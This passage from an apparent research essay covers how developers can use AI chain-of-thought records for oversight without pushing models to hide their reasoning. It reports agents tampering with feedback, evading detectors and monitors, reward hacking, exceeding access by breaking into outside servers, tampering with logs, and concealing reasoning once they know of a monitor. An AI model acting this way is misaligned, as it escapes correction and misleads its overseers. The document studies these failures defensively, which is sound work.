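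Even when discarding works, the test can't then be used to check the models that remain, because they have all passed it. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* divides models into aligned ones, schemers that the monitor catches and schemers that it misses. With invented shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, removing those it catches raises the share of undetected schemers from 10% to 14%. The post applies this calculation to training, with an added term for how training generalises, but the basic arithmetic also holds for discarding. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies to MacDermott that ordinary training objectives already contain many stand-ins for alignment, and that some tests are better used in training and others held in reserve. It is better to choose a version by testing what it does than by reading its reasoning, and doing so leaves the CoT available as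 a separate check.

### Separating the reader from the reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed an AI that gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI that can only answer questions. If it earns reward when its predictions come true, it may choose answers that influence readers into making them true. Their counterfactual oracle usually earns nothing, and people read its answer after it has shut down. Occasionally, the software hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the prediction automatically:

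reward = I × S(F, o)

The oracle receives a reward only if its answer stays hidden (I = 1), and S sets that reward by scoring the answer o against the true outcome F. If people read the answer (I = 0), the reward is zero, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same result in a causal diagram, where no path leads to the reward from the world in which people read the answer.

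In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a network, the oracle, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the oracle published a prediction of 6. The oracle's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning, so no real answer has to stay hidden.

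A developer can reverse this design to protect explanations. Before each training attempt, software randomly assigns it either to train the model or to go to readers. Attempts that train the model are rewarded only for their output, and nobody reads their CoTs. Attempts that go to readers receive no reward and don't update the model. Sending 2% of a million attempts to readers would give them 20,000 CoTs, and an alarmed reader could not lower the reward for any of them.

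The draw has to happen before anyone sees the text. If staff instead picked out the attempts that looked suspicious, they would be filtering the training data by its reasoning. Reading an attempt can also affect later ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting a question to a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer, because the first might anticipate that people would read the second's. Similarly, staff who read an unrewarded attempt may then change the tasks that train the model. The developer would still need to test for leaks in the attempts that earn rewards.

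### Rating an action the agent did not take

In decoupled approval, described in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent draws two actions independently at each step. It carries out one, and the supervisor's rating of the other updates the model.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to delete only local branches or to delete remote ones too. Local deletion deserves a rating of 1, and remote deletion deserves 0. Whenever the agent deletes remote branches, it also sends a message that reassures the supervisor so much that they add 2 to any rating. In ordinary training, remote deletion earns 2 and local deletion earns 1, so the agent learns to delete remote branches. With decoupled approval, the supervisor has seen the message half the time, whichever action is being rated. The average ratings are 2 for local deletion and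 1 for remote deletion, so local deletion still rates 1 point higher, as it deserves.

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples and could move the blocks that stored its feedback. An ordinary agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. Adding a penalty from a trained tampering detector didn't help, since the agent learned to get around the detector and tampered in 84% of episodes. An agent that learned from ratings of its own actions tampered in 18%, and one with decoupled approval tampered in 6%, the same rate as an agent that could not reach its feedback.

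The mathematical guarantee assumes that tampering shifts every rating equally. A general reassurance might do that, but an argument for deleting remote branches would raise the rating of that action in particular. The supervisor would therefore have to rate a proposed command without reading the agent's explanation, and know enough to judge the command before seeing its result.

### Reading later, or reading only totals

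A developer can wait until a training run has finished before reading any of its chains of thought. The readers then can't affect the run's rewards, but they also can't stop a bad habit from spreading during the run. Waiting doesn't protect the record if the agent expects a later reader, as members of the Federal Reserve's committee seem to have done.

Reading totals instead of individual explanations also weakens the link. In a count over 100,000 sessions, a single explanation changes the result by 0.001 percentage points. OpenAI used such rates to review a past training run and found that agents had increasingly probed systems they had no legitimate reason to access. Pressure returns if staff treat the total as a target, because they may keep adjusting the training until agents stop mentioning the behaviour.

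### From an alarm to a corrected model

The most practical design is to let an agent's recorded explanations prompt an investigation but require other evidence to settle it, as auditors do with managers' answers. Anthropic learned in 2026 why the agent's own account isn't enough. Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises, and the company at first reported that they appeared to have believed the targets were simulated, because they had regularly written this in their chains of thought. It later regretted making such a strong claim.

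Investigators reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, editing the evidence it saw. Stronger evidence that the environment was real barely changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A new CoT monitor would also have missed this incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

In the branch example, an inquiry could run as follows:

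1. A user asks the agent to clean up old branches. The developer has already decided that sessions the monitor can interrupt will never enter training.
2. The agent writes in its CoT, "The user may mean only local branches, but I'll include the remote ones." The monitor raises an alarm and the software holds the command.
3. The software asks the user which branches to delete. The user says only the local ones, and that answer settles whether the command may run.
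4. An engineer searches the command logs for other remote deletions that followed vague requests, including sessions with no alarm. This finds cases in which the agent made the same guess silently.
5. The engineer builds a training task with a vague request and both kinds of branch. The reward depends on whether the agent leaves remote branches alone unless it asks and the simulated user agrees. The grader sees the commands and that exchange, but no CoT.
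6. After retraining, the developer checks new tasks for unauthorised deletions and, separately, how often the CoT mentions doubt in the cases that remain.

If deletions fall from 10% to 1% of sessions and the CoT still reveals the guess in the same share of the remaining deletions, the repair has probably worked without making the agent hide its guesses more often. If the deletions continue and only the doubts disappear from the CoT, pressure has reached it by some route the developer missed. The fourth step matters most for avoiding indirect selection, because an engineer who studied only the sessions with alarms would correct only the guesses that the CoT reveals.

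### What if the record reveals serious misconduct?

OpenAI faced this problem when its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives enough detail to compare four possible responses.

Ignoring misconduct can let it continue, and training can reinforce it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled an outage in early July didn't see the significance of this, and staff rebuilt the affected server and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July agents had a new message board, and on 11 July they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI found that training had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during a run that contributed to the model responsible.

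**Stopping the run.** OpenAI quarantined the model's weights. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. For the most severe alarms, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A stopped run puts no further pressure on the model's written reasoning. Pressure can return when staff decide where to restart, because the last version with clean-looking reasoning may already have been cheating without mentioning it there.

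Stopping is also expensive, so staff need convincing evidence of misalignment before they do it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that this evidence will probably have to come from what the model does.

**Fixing the cause and retraining.** Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that had no honest way to succeed kept looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. These graders can judge an agent by its actions and final message, without the CoT. Retraining from a version that predates the cheating costs more than continuing from the affected weights, but the new model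 is less likely to inherit the cheating.

**Training against the text** has more in its favour than OpenAI's 2025 experiment suggests. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites the objection that the monitor in that experiment read only the chain of thought, so the easiest way to pass was to hide the plan. It also describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to plant backdoors while evading two monitors, one that read only its code and one that also read its reasoning. The model could not use its reasoning to plant backdoors more successfully without alerting the second monitor.

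*Steering RL Training* found that penalising flagged attempts reduced reward hacking more than screening them out, at every level of monitor accuracy tested. But penalties from less accurate monitors hurt coding performance more, and some models learned to exploit the monitors' flaws.

After serious misconduct, the developer most needs to know whether the misconduct has stopped, and penalizing the CoT weakens the evidence for that. The developer should instead stop the run, confirm the misconduct from the model's actions, repair the cause and retrain, keeping the CoT as an independent check. If it can't find a cause to repair, it can still decline to release the model. Even *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* says that developers should probably not deploy a model they catch scheming.

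### Can a model anticipate the rules?

Developers publish their monitoring policies, so later models may learn about them. A model that expects its text to have consequences could conceal things even if no reward depended on the text. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels showed that this can happen. They first trained eight models on documents that taught them to hide product defects from customers. They then trained one copy of each model on more such documents and another on documents about a chain-of-thought monitor whose alarms led to shutdown. None of the documents contained examples of concealed reasoning.

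The first copy of GPT-OSS-120B deceived the customer without alerting the monitor in 3.1% of defect cases, and the second did so in 50.9%. The effect was much smaller in a harder task, where the model had to work out a command for stealing credentials. When the researchers later penalised reasoning about cheating on coding problems, models that knew about the monitor learned to cheat undetected about 40% faster.

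Their documents were far more concentrated than the ordinary public writing a model would see. A commenter also offers a less sinister explanation. The documents included a rule against revealing internal information to outsiders, so the model may have applied that rule to a CoT it thought outsiders would read.

Reinforcement learning may make models more responsive to beliefs about what graders reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of a model saved at different points in one OpenAI training run, before any safety training. They taught one copy of each version that graders rewarded a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user, preferred the opposite. They taught a second copy the reverse. Later versions followed the graders' preference more often than earlier ones. In honesty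 tests, beliefs about what graders rewarded affected a late version's behaviour much more than an early version's.

Models may also behave differently depending on who they think is reading. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. OpenAI notes the opposite risk, that a model working where data retention is sensitive may conclude that nobody is likely to log and review its actions.

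This complicates the ranking of uses. Choosing between models and stopping runs convey very little information to training, but they could be the strongest reasons for a model to conceal its reasoning if it understands these uses and wants to avoid replacement. None of these experiments tested a policy of reading explanations without rewarding or penalising them. Researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by teaching one copy of a model that developers use its CoT only for investigation, teaching another that they discard models because of their CoT, and comparing how candid the copies are.

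### Retention, access and outside inspection

Old records can reveal incidents that an earlier search missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August 2026 it found a fourth, dating from January, in transcripts that the first search had not covered. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no others as severe. A company that deleted its records after six months would have lost the record of the January incident before August. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in sets out rules for alarms and pauses, but no period for keeping CoTs.

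Developers also need to store the record where agents can't alter it. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during the Hugging Face break-in, according to Greenblatt (2026). Developers could also give the record to a team that doesn't set rewards, much as NASA receives pilots' reports on the FAA's behalf.

Outside investigators have begun inspections with the companies' agreement. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises examining the Hugging Face incident. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Anthropic has given METR, where Wijk and Cotra work, an initial eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's own incidents. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic staff may share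 confidential information with METR.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that transcripts aren't enough and that outside investigators also need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. That would let them test whether a rewarded loophole caused the misconduct, which a chain of thought alone can't establish.

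Anthropic has also published the full Mythos 5 transcript for others to study. This lets outsiders check the company's conclusions, but it may put the transcript, and every discussion of how the model was caught, into the training data of later models. Giving inspectors private access instead avoids most of that risk, but everyone else must then rely on the inspectors' account.
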